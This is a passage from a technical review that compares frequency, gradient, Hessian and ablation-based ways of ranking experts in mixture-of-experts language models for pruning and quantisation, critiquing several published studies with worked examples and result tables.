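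A more basic problem with using a training loss is that training pushes the average gradient toward zero. *RTAQ* (2026) notes that model compression methods often drop the first-order term for this reason. If training reached that point, every router row would have a gradient near zero when averaged over enough training text, including the rows of indispensable experts. A high score on a few prompts would then mainly show that further training on those prompts would change the row, which doesn't mean the expert is important.

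Real models don't reach that point exactly, and gradients for individual tokens can be large even when their average is zero. The ablation estimate for an expert, the average of −r_e/(1 − g_e), can also be large when the average of r_e is zero, because the denominator varies between tokens. This is another reason to combine the terms for each token before averaging.

Some methods use a loss that measures how far a modified model's output is from the original's. This loss is at its minimum, zero, for the unmodified model, so its first-order gradient there is zero for every expert. Ding and colleagues measure their loss against the layer's original output, but first scale all the expert outputs slightly, probably to get a nonzero gradient.

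### The Hessian trace

When the first-order term vanishes, the next term in the Taylor expansion describes how the loss curves. For a small change δ in an expert's weights,

ΔL ≈ ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H holds the second derivatives for every pair of weights. An OLMoE expert has about 6.3 million weights, so its Hessian would have roughly 40 trillion entries. The trace Tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries, is a common summary. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) divides this trace by the number of weights and gives more bits to the parts of a network where the result is larger.

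The trace suits this purpose because rounding errors are small and point in many directions. If rounding adds an independent error with variance σ² to each weight, the expected second-order change in the loss is ½ σ² Tr(H). Removing an expert is a large change in one particular direction, so the trace is less suitable for predicting its effect.

Nobody has to build the full Hessian to estimate its trace. *PyHessian* (2019) explains a method that uses random vectors v whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

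Tr(H) = average of vᵀHv over random v

For example, let H have rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), so its trace is 4. The vector (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. The other two possible vectors give the same two values, so the average is 4. The off-diagonal entries cancel in the average because their signs vary at random.

Computing Hv takes two backward passes. The first gives the gradient ∇L, and the second differentiates the single number ∇L·v, as *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) describes. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of random vectors. *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* (2021) used 300 for a small image network, which took about 100 seconds on one GPU.

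Chitty-Venkata, Ye and Emani (2025), in *MoPEQ*, use this method to decide how many bits to give each expert in several vision-language models. Their loss, however, is the Frobenius norm of the expert's own weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a matrix W with n weights, one can work out the trace exactly:

Tr(H) = (n − 1) / ‖W‖

The random vectors therefore estimate a number that depends only on the size of the weights, and matrices with smaller weights get higher scores. Chitty-Venkata and colleagues present the lack of calibration data as an advantage, because the scores can't be biased towards one dataset. Without that data, the scores also can't show whether an expert matters more for maths than for poetry.

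An alternative that requires less computation keeps the prediction loss but replaces the Hessian with squared gradients. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an NVIDIA model report, scores a component by multiplying the squared error that rounding causes in each output entry by the squared gradient for that entry and summing the products. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a similar score and finds that experts are comparatively insensitive to low precision. The component that turns final hidden states into predictions accounts for nearly half of the sensitivity to a 4-bit format. However, the method applies one decision to all the routed experts in a layer, so this result doesn't distinguish between individual experts.

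### Time and memory

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices by vectors. For each matrix, the forward pass does one multiplication, and a full backward pass does two of about the same size, one to get the gradient for the input and one for the weights. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as long as the forward pass, and the two together take about three times as long as a forward pass alone. If the software tracks gradients only for the router weights, it can skip most of the weight gradients, and the total falls to about twice as long as a forward pass.

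| Method | Passes over the text |
|---|---|
| Counting router choices or measuring outputs | 1 forward |
| Router-gradient score or first-order importance | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Hessian trace with 50 random vectors | About 100 backward, plus the forward computation |
| Removing each expert in turn | 1 forward per expert (256 in Mixtral, 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B) |

Ding and colleagues compared the compute time of their estimate with that of removing experts one by one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, removal took 130 GPU-hours and the estimate took 5.2, a 25-fold difference. For three models with 60 or 64 experts per layer, the difference was about 14-fold. The saving grows with the number of experts per layer because they use one backward pass to estimate the effect of removing each expert in a layer. A single backward pass from the model's prediction loss gives d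 at every layer, so in principle it could save considerably more time. Ding and colleagues' second-order estimate matched actual removal almost exactly but took about 17 times as long as their first-order one.

Memory is often the harder constraint, because the backward pass needs stored results from the forward pass. In Mixtral, each chosen expert produces two intermediate vectors of 14,336 entries per token. Storing these for both chosen experts in all 32 layers takes about 7.5 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, at two bytes per entry, and the attention parts need additional memory. The software can store less and recompute each layer during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation.

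Computing gradients only for the routers also avoids storing a gradient for every weight. Gradients for all of Mixtral's weights would take up as much memory as the weights themselves, or more than 90 GB at two bytes each. The routers have about a million weights in total, so their gradients take around 2 MB. The claim in *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, that first-order scores need no additional memory is true only in comparison with ordinary backpropagation. Unlike counting router choices, computing these scores requires storing intermediate results.

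## Where frequency and sensitivity disagree

Activation frequency and sensitivity can rank the same experts in opposite orders. An expert can run on nearly half of all tokens and barely affect the predictions, or run on very few and affect them strongly. Most of the evidence comes from pruning, which deletes experts, and quantisation, which stores their weights with fewer bits. The two scores often disagree, partly because of how researchers calculate them.

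### Four combinations

Take four of the eight experts in an invented layer with top-2 routing:

| Expert | Type | Activation frequency | Rise in loss per token it processes, if removed | Rise in loss averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frequent, sensitive | 45% | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| B | Frequent, insensitive | 40% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| C | Rare, sensitive | 4% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| D | Rare, insensitive | 3% | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

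Expert B runs ten times as often as expert C, but removing C does five times as much damage overall and 50 times as much per token processed. Deleting the two least-used experts would remove C and keep B.

The last two columns also rank the experts differently, with C first by damage per use and A first by total damage. Total damage already includes frequency, because the tokens an expert doesn't process add nothing to it. First-order importance can be either a per-use or a total score, depending on whether one averages it over only the tokens the expert processes or over the whole text.

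Total damage better predicts what happens on text like the sample, but damage per use is more likely to carry over to other text. If new text contained ten times as much of the material that C handles, C's total damage would rise to 0.20, more than A's in the original text.

### Sixteen ways to choose which experts to delete

In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to delete from Mixtral. Four are calculated from the weights alone, such as the length of an expert's row in the router's weight matrix. Four use routing, including activation frequency and the share of the vocabulary that an expert receives. Four use the experts' outputs, and four use the gradients of the experts' weights.

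Deleting the experts with the smallest activation norm or the lowest gradient entropy worked best, and both criteria beat frequency. Activation norm measures the overall size of an expert's outputs. Gradient entropy adds up the logarithms of the gradients' standard deviations. It largely measures size too, since doubling every gradient raises every term by log 2.

The comparison of all 16 criteria included a little fine-tuning after each round of deletions, so it doesn't describe a frozen model's weights alone. For the two best criteria, Jaiswal and colleagues also report results without fine-tuning. These are perplexities on C4, where the full model scores 7.44 and lower is better:

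| Experts deleted | Procedure | Random choice | Smallest activation norm | Lowest gradient entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All at once | 12.74 | 8.56 | 8.47 |
| 25% | In rounds | 10.98 | 8.53 | 8.41 |
| 50% | All at once | 17.08 | 14.74 | 15.37 |
| 50% | In rounds | 15.85 | 10.44 | 10.72 |
| 75% | All at once | 36.92 | 30.59 | 35.83 |
| 75% | In rounds | 32.73 | 17.39 | 17.70 |

The gradient criterion is slightly better at 25% and slightly worse after that, so the backward pass helped very little here. Recalculating the scores after each round made a much larger difference at 50% and 75%. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out that the usual pruning scores ignore interactions between experts. Recalculating the scores after each round can capture some of these interactions.

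The activation norm's success doesn't clearly show that sensitivity is a better measure than frequency, because the norm also depends on frequency. It accumulates over tokens, so an expert that receives four times as many similar tokens gets twice the score. It also doesn't measure an expert's effect on the loss. The study tested only the base and chat versions of Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, and the results may not hold for models with hundreds per layer.

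### Rare experts in larger models

Choosing experts by frequency works much worse in some of those larger models. Lasby and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts in Kimi-K2, which has 384 routed experts per layer. Choosing which to delete by frequency cut the average coding score from 63.1 to 28.4. Choosing by REAP, which averages each expert's contribution over the tokens it processes, gave a score of 64.0.

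Removing experts by frequency can work about as well as REAP on one task but worse on another. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B did about equally well on code with either method. On general multiple-choice questions, it scored 60.0 with frequency and 66.5 with REAP, compared with 72.1 for the full model. Lasby and colleagues had used code to choose which experts to remove, so some experts that rarely ran on code were probably useful for the questions.

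*PreMoE* (2025) describes both kinds of mismatch in DeepSeek-R1. On code, the router selects some experts thousands of times but rarely ranks them first, while it selects others rarely but almost always ranks them first when it does. Using a score based on this distinction to choose which half of the experts to keep gave 66.4% on code, about 60 percentage points more than keeping the most frequently selected half. A high router rank doesn't itself show that an expert affects the predictions, but the gap shows that choosing by frequency removed experts that were essential for code.

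Removing experts gives more direct evidence. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Sparsely-Activated Large Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) measured how much the output of LLaMA-MoE changed when an expert was removed. One of the least-used experts had one of the largest effects. The paper measured the change in output rather than in loss, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions became worse.

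*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that deleting the least active quarter of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts lowered its scores on maths benchmarks by more than 10%, so those experts aren't redundant as a group. But the loss alone doesn't show that frequency was a poor criterion for choosing which experts to delete, because deleting any other quarter might have lowered the scores more.

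### MoPEQ and the Hessian trace

Quantisation also requires ranking the experts, because rounding degrades some more than others. Chitty-Venkata and colleagues compared frequency with their Hessian score in four vision-language models (MolmoE-1B and the tiny, small and base versions of DeepSeek-VL2). They sorted the experts into three groups by score and gave the groups 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight.

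The frequency and Hessian scores picked out different experts. Frequency was fairly even in the DeepSeek models and much less even in MolmoE-1B. The Hessian scores were generally highest in early layers, so those layers received more bits. Frequency can't be higher overall in some layers than in others, because every layer selects the same number of experts per token.

They also multiplied the two scores after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

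importance = rescaled frequency × rescaled Hessian trace

Multiplying frequency by damage per use would give total damage, so the idea is reasonable. But the rescaling sets the least-used expert's frequency to exactly zero, which makes that expert's importance zero too, however sensitive it is.

Chitty-Venkata and colleagues conclude that sensitivity matters more than frequency. Their results don't clearly support this. The following counts cover the versions that ranked all of a model's experts together:

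| Model | Size with frequency | Size with Hessian | Tests where Hessian beat frequency | Tests where the product beat frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoE-1B | 2.80 GB | 3.41 GB | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 2.41 GB | 2.35 GB | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 7.31 GB | 7.14 GB | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (base) | 11.04 GB | 10.49 GB | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Across all 35 comparisons, the Hessian score won 17, frequency won 17, and one was a tie. Eight of the Hessian score's wins came from MolmoE-1B, where its version was 22% larger. The grouping method doesn't fix the average number of bits, so those wins may reflect less compression. In the DeepSeek models, the Hessian versions were 2% to 5% smaller, which put them at a slight disadvantage.

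In the small and base DeepSeek models, storing all the experts at 8 bits already cut accuracy on a test of diagrams by about 15 percentage points. Rounding to 8 bits is usually almost harmless, so something else in the set-up probably caused most of that loss. This makes the smaller differences between scores hard to interpret.

This Hessian score depends only on the size of the weights, so the study shows that frequency and weight size select different experts. It doesn't compare frequency with the sensitivity of the model's predictions.

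### Counting frequency once, twice or not at all

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MODE*, measured sensitivity more directly and without gradients. They reduced one expert at a time to 2 bits and compared the model's predictions for its first output token before and after. In layer 12 of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the more frequently used experts were generally more sensitive, but two experts with low-to-moderate frequency were also highly sensitive.

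Both of these experts mainly process text. An image can produce hundreds or thousands of tokens, so overall frequency mostly reflects how the router handles images. Chen and colleagues calculated frequency separately for text and images, then averaged the two. Choosing which experts got an extra bit by this average gave better results on two benchmarks than choosing by overall frequency. Part of the apparent conflict between frequency and sensitivity therefore came from pooling text and image tokens when measuring frequency.

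The paper's final method multiplies frequency by the measured sensitivity for each kind of token. But it averages that sensitivity over the whole sample, so the sensitivity already includes frequency. In the invented example, multiplying total damage by frequency again gives 0.0016 for B and 0.0008 for C, which puts B back above C. The full method beat a frequency-based one by 6.6 points at 2 bits (63.3 against 56.7), but it also counted frequency differently, so the gain doesn't show that the multiplication helped.

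*ProQuant* (2026) does the opposite and divides the damage from quantising each expert by the number of tokens that expert processed. At an average of 2 bits per expert, this raised the mean score on six benchmarks from 47.84 to 61.40. Accuracy fell on only one of them, a version of MMLU. *ProQuant* suggests this is because routing on that benchmark resembles routing on the web text used to calculate the experts' scores. This fits the idea that damage per token carries over better to unfamiliar text, while frequency helps when the sample text resembles the test text.

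A gradient score can also include frequency without an explicit multiplication. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMQ*, estimate the damage from rounding an expert as

average over tokens of Σ (change in output entry)² × (gradient for that entry)²

The output here is the whole layer's, so tokens that don't use the expert contribute zero. Because the gradients all come from the model's prediction loss, the estimates are comparable across layers. At 2.5 bits per expert, Mixtral scored about 3% higher on MMLU with this method than with an earlier one based partly on frequency. But Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned the routers, so the gradient score may not account for the whole improvement.

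Frequency and gradient scores from the original model may also describe a heavily compressed model poorly. After Mixtral's experts were reduced to 1.5 bits, more than 40% of tokens went to different experts.

### Other tests of routing as a guide to quantisation

*MixMoMo* (2026) quantised each active expert in layer 18 of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B to 4 bits, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's final predictions. Some experts with low router scores were among the more sensitive. This tests sensitivity directly, but only in one layer, and router scores are not the same as activation frequency.

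Liu (2026) tested whether routing could identify the layers sensitive to quantization in *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity*. Because average frequency is the same in every layer, Liu used other features, such as how unevenly a layer uses its experts and how much its routing changes between the prompt and the response. Liu ran the tests on code with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, moving bits between layers while keeping the total fixed.

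At about 2.7 bits per weight, the model's predictions diverged from those of an 8-bit version by 0.0381 to 0.0382 when routing features determined each layer's precision, and by 0.0377 to 0.0378 when precision was assigned at random. Giving every layer the same precision reduced the divergence to 0.0343. The routing features therefore contained no useful information for allocating precision between layers. Liu didn't measure each layer's sensitivity directly, so it isn't clear how much a perfect ranking would have helped. The result also provides little evidence about differences between experts within a layer.

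*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why some less active experts may need more precision, and proposes choosing each expert's precision by how much the length of its router row changes during training. This measure worked better than frequency in Switch Transformer and Mixtral, but calculating it requires the weights from before and after training, so a single frozen model isn't enough.

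### Router gradients in Mixtral and other models

Siddiky measured activation frequency and router-gradient scores in Mixtral on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. For a benign prompt, it took an average of 151 of the 256 experts to cover 80% of the routing, but only 52 to cover 80% of the gradient score. The harmful prompts gave similar averages of 154 and 58. The highest gradient scores were in the last layers.

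The figures of 151 and 52 are not directly comparable. Siddiky normalised the frequencies so that they added up to one in each layer, but didn't do the same for the gradients. Frequencies would have equal totals in every layer anyway, because each token selects two experts per layer. No expert can receive more than half of its layer's selections, so the smallest number of experts that could cover 80% is

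0.8 × 32 / 0.5 = 51.2, or 52 experts

Frequency has the same total in every layer, so it will always look spread out. The frequency figure would still be 52 even if every token used the same two experts in each layer.

Gradient scores have no such constraint. On benign prompts, the highest score in a layer rose about 93-fold from the first layer to the last. The last layer accounts for 42% of the sum of these highest scores, and the last eight layers for 69%. If the layers' total gradient scores followed the same pattern but all eight experts within each layer scored equally, about 134 experts would cover 80% of the total, compared with 205 if every layer also had the same total. Differences between layers can therefore produce much of the concentration even if no expert scores higher than the others in its layer.

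These differences needn't reflect importance. If a layer's hidden states were multiplied by ten, and the router's weights and the experts' input weights were divided by ten, the model's predictions would stay the same. But the gradient for each router row would be ten times as large, because it is proportional to the hidden state. Raw gradients from different layers therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

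Comparing experts within a layer avoids this problem. On benign prompts, the effective number of experts averaged 6.7 out of eight for frequency. For gradients, it was roughly 4.5 to 5.9 in most layers and 2.9 in the last. Gradients are still more concentrated than frequency, but the contrast is much smaller than the one between 151 and 52.

The small number of prompts is another limitation. When Siddiky averaged the benign prompts' scores before ranking experts, the number of experts needed to cover 80% rose to 176 for frequency and 94 for gradients. Different prompts must therefore have different high-scoring experts, but ten prompts are too few to tell how much of this variation is noise. The difference between the benign and harmful groups is also too small to interpret with samples of this size.

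*DyMoE* (2026) quantised all the experts in one layer of Mixtral at a time to 2 bits, and accuracy fell most when the layer was an early one. An error there can grow as it passes through the rest of the model. Jaiswal and colleagues also found two experts in early layers of Mixtral whose removal caused an abrupt drop in performance. These results are compatible with Siddiky's measurements, since changing an expert is different from slightly changing its router row. But they show that a large router gradient in the last layers isn't a reason to treat the early experts as unimportant.

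*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) reports that in five models, experts chosen by gradient had a larger effect on refusal behaviour than experts chosen by frequency. The gradient came from the loss for predicting the prompt, so it does not directly measure an expert's role in refusals.

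## Testing the scores by changing or removing experts

Activation frequency, contribution size and gradients all describe a model that is running normally. Ablation tests an expert's importance more directly by removing its contribution. Like counting router choices, it needs no gradients or retraining, but it takes many more forward passes.

### Ways to remove an expert

The effect of an ablation depends on what happens to the rest of the layer. The simplest method sets the expert's output to zero and leaves the other gate weights alone. A second method rescales the remaining gate weights so they sum to one again. Researchers can also lower the expert's router score before the router chooses, so the next expert in the ranking takes its place.

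Suppose each expert outputs a single number. The router chooses expert 1, which has a gate weight of 0.6 and outputs 5, and expert 2, which has a gate weight of 0.4 and outputs 4. Expert 3 ranks next, with a weight of 0.3 on the same scale, and would output 5.

| What happens to expert 1 | Calculation | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 | 4.6 |
| Its output becomes zero | 0.4 × 4 | 1.6 |
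| Expert 2's gate weight is rescaled | 1.0 × 4 | 4.0 |
| Expert 3 replaces it | (0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.7 | 4.4 |

Zeroing has the largest effect here, mostly because it shrinks the total. In a model that normally rescales its gate weights, some of the damage may come from this unusually small output rather than from losing the expert. Replacement has the smallest effect because expert 3 is a good substitute. A small effect after replacement therefore means the model can do without the expert, but the expert may still contribute a lot when it is present.

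Researchers also choose where to remove the expert. If they remove it at one token and measure the loss there, they see only its effect on the next prediction. If they remove it throughout a text, later tokens also receive altered information from earlier ones, so the damage can build up.

### The number of forward passes

Removing each of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B in turn takes 6,144 passes over the sample text, plus one with the model intact. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, the model would process about 614 million tokens, which would take 17 hours at 10,000 tokens per second.

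Removing an expert doesn't affect earlier layers, so each pass can start from saved hidden states at the expert's own layer, which roughly halves the computation. Testing a single token takes much less, because zeroing an expert that didn't run has no effect, so only the 8 experts that ran in each of the 48 layers need testing, 384 in total.

Testing combinations of experts is impractical because 6,144 experts form nearly 19 million pairs. Researchers therefore usually use a score that takes less compute to pick candidates, then remove only those. They can use the gradient estimates described earlier or routing counts, provided that these scores predict which experts matter.

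### An audit of four common scores

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether they do. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four scores averaged over a body of text: activation frequency, the size of an expert's activations (activation norm), its mean gate weight when it runs, and the standard deviation of its activations. For each score, they ran the same test at five layers of each model:

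1. Sample 200 token positions from Wikipedia text.
2. At each position, rank the experts that the router chose by the score.
3. Zero the output of the highest-ranked expert at that position and record the rise in loss for the next token.
4. Restore it and do the same with the lowest-ranked expert.
5. Subtract the second rise from the first.

If the score predicts importance, this difference should be positive on average. Engmann and colleagues reported it as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Because they ran 20 tests per model, they required a t-test p-value below 0.0025. They also required the result to hold in a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

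None of the 60 tests met this standard, and every effect was below 0.23. A control, which ranked the experts by their gate weights at the token itself, predicted the more important expert only in OLMoE's last layer, with d = 0.231 and a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.37.

Engmann and colleagues were not entirely consistent about which results they accepted. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the standard deviation of activations had almost the same effect (d = 0.222, t-test p = 0.002) as the OLMoE result they accepted, but they dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The Wilcoxon p-value for the OLMoE result was 0.019, which is also above the corrected threshold for the control (0.01), so applying the same rule to both results would mean accepting both or neither.

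They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as one would expect if the scores had no predictive value. But 44 of the 60 effects were positive. Averaging the published effects over the five layers of each model gives:

| Score | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 10 of 15 |
| Activation norm | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 14 of 15 |
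| Mean gate weight when running | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |
| Gate weight at the token (control) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 13 of 15 |

If activation norm had no predictive value and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least 14 positive effects would be about 1 in 2,000. The tests probably aren't fully independent, but a small real effect seems more likely than none. The effect is also nearly as large as the control's average effect.

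An effect this small is of little use at a single token. If the differences roughly followed a normal distribution, the expert with the larger activation norm would be more important about 53% of the time. But a weak tendency can add up over a whole text, which may be why Jaiswal and colleagues found activation norm to be one of the best criteria for pruning Mixtral.

The audit could easily have missed effects of this size. Each 95% interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, and the corrected t-test would detect a true effect of 0.1 only about 5% of the time.

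### Redundancy within a layer

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest gate weight. They did this at 500 token positions in each of layers 0, 1, 7, 8, 9 and 15. The mean rise in loss, in nats (natural-log units), was:

| Experts removed, out of 8 | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
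| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five earlier layers, removing seven of the eight chosen experts raised the mean loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to a 9% rise in perplexity. In the last layer, removing only two had a larger effect.

The rise at individual positions varied widely around these averages. With seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 in every layer. But at the worst 5% of positions, the rise was at least 0.709 in layer 9, enough to halve the probability of the correct token, and at least 2.633 in layer 15, enough to divide it by about 14.

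Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning succeeds in such models because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to remove looks harmless. This fits their single-layer results, but deleting experts from every layer is a much larger change. When Lasby and colleagues did this in Kimi-K2, they found that the criterion for choosing which experts to delete made a very large difference.

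*Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reduced the number of experts used in every layer at once. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored the same on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, with five experts per token instead of six. But Qwen3-30B-A3B's performance collapsed completely when it used fewer than three of its usual eight. A model that tolerates a large loss in one layer may therefore not tolerate the same loss in every layer.

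### What the audit leaves open

The audit measured the loss only at the token where an expert was removed, so it couldn't have detected super experts such as the two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose removal harms the model mostly by changing how later tokens attend to the first token.

None of the four scores compares two kinds of text, so the results don't directly apply to the difference score, which measures how much more often an expert runs on one kind of text than on another. For example, an expert that handles chemistry may run with unremarkable overall frequency and have no effect on a Wikipedia article about a football club. Engmann and colleagues also didn't test gradient scores, or models such as Mixtral that have few experts per layer.

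Random tokens also make an effect hard to see, because the choice of experts barely matters for most of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tested this by replacing the whole set of chosen experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token in a correct solution to a hard maths problem, the researchers tried 32 alternative sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 with the highest router scores.

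For 79% of tokens, the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability above 90%. The router's own choice gave 99.6% on these tokens and the best set gave 99.8%, so almost any choice would have worked. For another 7% of tokens, the alternatives averaged 50% or less. The router's own choice gave 40.2% on these and the best set gave 60.6%.

Some of that 20-point gap is due to luck, since the best of many alternatives will usually beat any single choice. The router's own set ranked in the top ten of 33 on 37% of these uncertain tokens, compared with the 30% expected by chance, so it was slightly better than a typical alternative. Still, the wide range of outcomes shows that the choice of experts matters on these tokens. The pattern was similar in the three other models tested.

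Removing a single expert can also have a large effect on a model's output when the prompt is suitable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with a different kind of router, removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was one of the largest effects found, so it isn't representative of experts in general.

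### Boosting task experts in other languages

Bandarkar and colleagues used the difference score on English data to find experts that run much more often on maths or medicine than on general text. They then tested these experts by raising their router scores, either by half a standard deviation of the layer's scores or to the highest score in the layer, while three models answered questions in other languages.

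Bandarkar and colleagues intervened only in the middle layers, where the models route different languages most similarly, and boosted 2 to 23 experts. Average scores across the non-English languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on school maths and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on medicine. English maths scores fell slightly in all three models. This fits their explanation that the models already use these experts in English but not enough in other languages.

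The evidence from suppressing experts is arguably stronger. Suppressing the maths and medicine experts in the middle layers greatly reduced performance, while suppressing those in the early and late layers did little harm. The pattern was reversed for experts that specialise in non-English text. A difference in general fragility between layers can't easily explain these opposite patterns.

The gains from boosting are less certain. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the selection threshold and boost strength for each model, and using slightly different layers turned the gains into losses. If they tuned these settings on the test questions, the gains are probably overestimated. The maths test also uses the same 250 questions in every language, so ten languages provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

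### Removing the experts for one fact

A much larger effect comes from experts selected for a single question. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others. One of their questions asks which species first made stone tools. For each question, they selected experts as follows:

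1. Ask the question in 12 to 42 languages and record each expert's average gate weight over the prompt and the answer.
2. Exclude the first and last few layers, as well as experts with high weights on many different questions.
3. Subtract each expert's average weight for the language, to remove general preferences for that language.
4. Keep the experts with significantly higher weights when the answer was right than when it was wrong, provided that the difference was large enough.
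5. If more than 25 remain, keep the 25 with the strongest results.

They then lowered the router scores of all these experts together, so that the router picked replacements, and asked the question again. To see whether any group of experts would have had the same effect, they repeated this with the experts for a different question and with random sets of the same size. The results show the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

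| Experts removed | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the question (20.4 and 16.7 on average) | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random sets of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The experts removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B made up less than 0.3% of its total. Removing the experts for other questions had little effect, so the selected experts aren't simply needed for answering questions in general.

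These experts might help write the answer rather than recall the fact. The average gate weights include those for the answer's tokens, and a correct answer contains different words from a wrong one. Experts that process the words "Homo habilis" could therefore pass the selection even if another part of the model retrieved the name. Removing the experts for a different question doesn't rule this out, because those experts would be associated with a different answer. Selecting experts on the prompt tokens alone would help separate the two explanations.

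The method also works only for facts that a model recalls unreliably. Removing the selected experts had much less effect when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Raising the experts' scores in all languages didn't help the model answer correctly, so these experts may be necessary for a correct answer in some cases but are not sufficient.

### Counterfactual expert impact

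Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, selected experts by ablation instead of routing. Their score, counterfactual expert impact (CEI), is the average rise in loss on difficult tokens when an expert is removed and the remaining gate weights are rescaled:

CEI_e = average of (loss without expert e − loss with expert e)

The average covers only the difficult tokens that the expert processed. Some experts with high scores received low router probabilities. Hu and colleagues call these experts "dormant" and argue that they hold rare knowledge that the router often fails to use.

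To use that knowledge, they changed the ranking that decides which experts run:

new score = router probability + 0.1 × CEI, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

They also moved some capacity from layers that seemed less important for difficult tokens to layers that seemed more important, keeping the total number of active experts about the same. The average score on six measures of factual accuracy rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the ranking alone accounted for 1.3 of the 1.9 points gained.

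Hu and colleagues based the scores on only 100 tokens, the most difficult 10% of 1,000 tokens of web text. With even routing, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process about six of these. Difficult tokens in web text also include unusual names and typing errors, which have little to do with factual knowledge.

The bonus also changes the ranking more than its size suggests. The average router probability in a layer of 128 experts is 0.008, so a bonus of up to 0.1 could put the same few experts among the chosen eight for almost every token. Hu and colleagues compared their method with random routing, which did much worse than the original model. Shuffling the CEI scores among the experts in each layer would be a better control, because it would test whether it matters which experts receive the bonus.

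Most of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's improvement came from two of the three measures based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the other four measures, the average gain was only about one point. The results suggest that changing the router's choices can improve accuracy, but they are weak evidence that particular experts store particular facts.

### Whether contrast or numbers explain the difference

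The studies of task experts and of single facts differ from the audit in at least two ways: they selected experts by comparing different inputs, and they changed several experts together. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues selected experts for a task but removed them one at a time, which helps to separate these two differences.

Some experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B run especially often on maths, and many of these are much less active on code or general questions. Removing these experts one at a time while the model processed 1,000 maths questions barely changed its predictions in most cases, but three removals had a large effect. Removing expert 18 in layer 9 had the largest. When forced to use that expert on 24 problems it had previously got wrong, the model solved five, although it might also have solved some on a second attempt without the change.

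| Study | How the experts were chosen | Changed together | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engmann and colleagues | Overall scores on Wikipedia text | 1, at one token | No score reliably identified the more important expert |
| Chen and colleagues | Frequent use on maths | 1 | Large for three experts, very small for most |
| Bandarkar and colleagues, languages | More use on a task than on general text | 2 to 23 | Average gains of 0.7 to 2.6 points |
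| Bandarkar and colleagues, facts | More weight when the answer was right | About 17 to 20 | 35.5% to 48.0% of correct answers lost |
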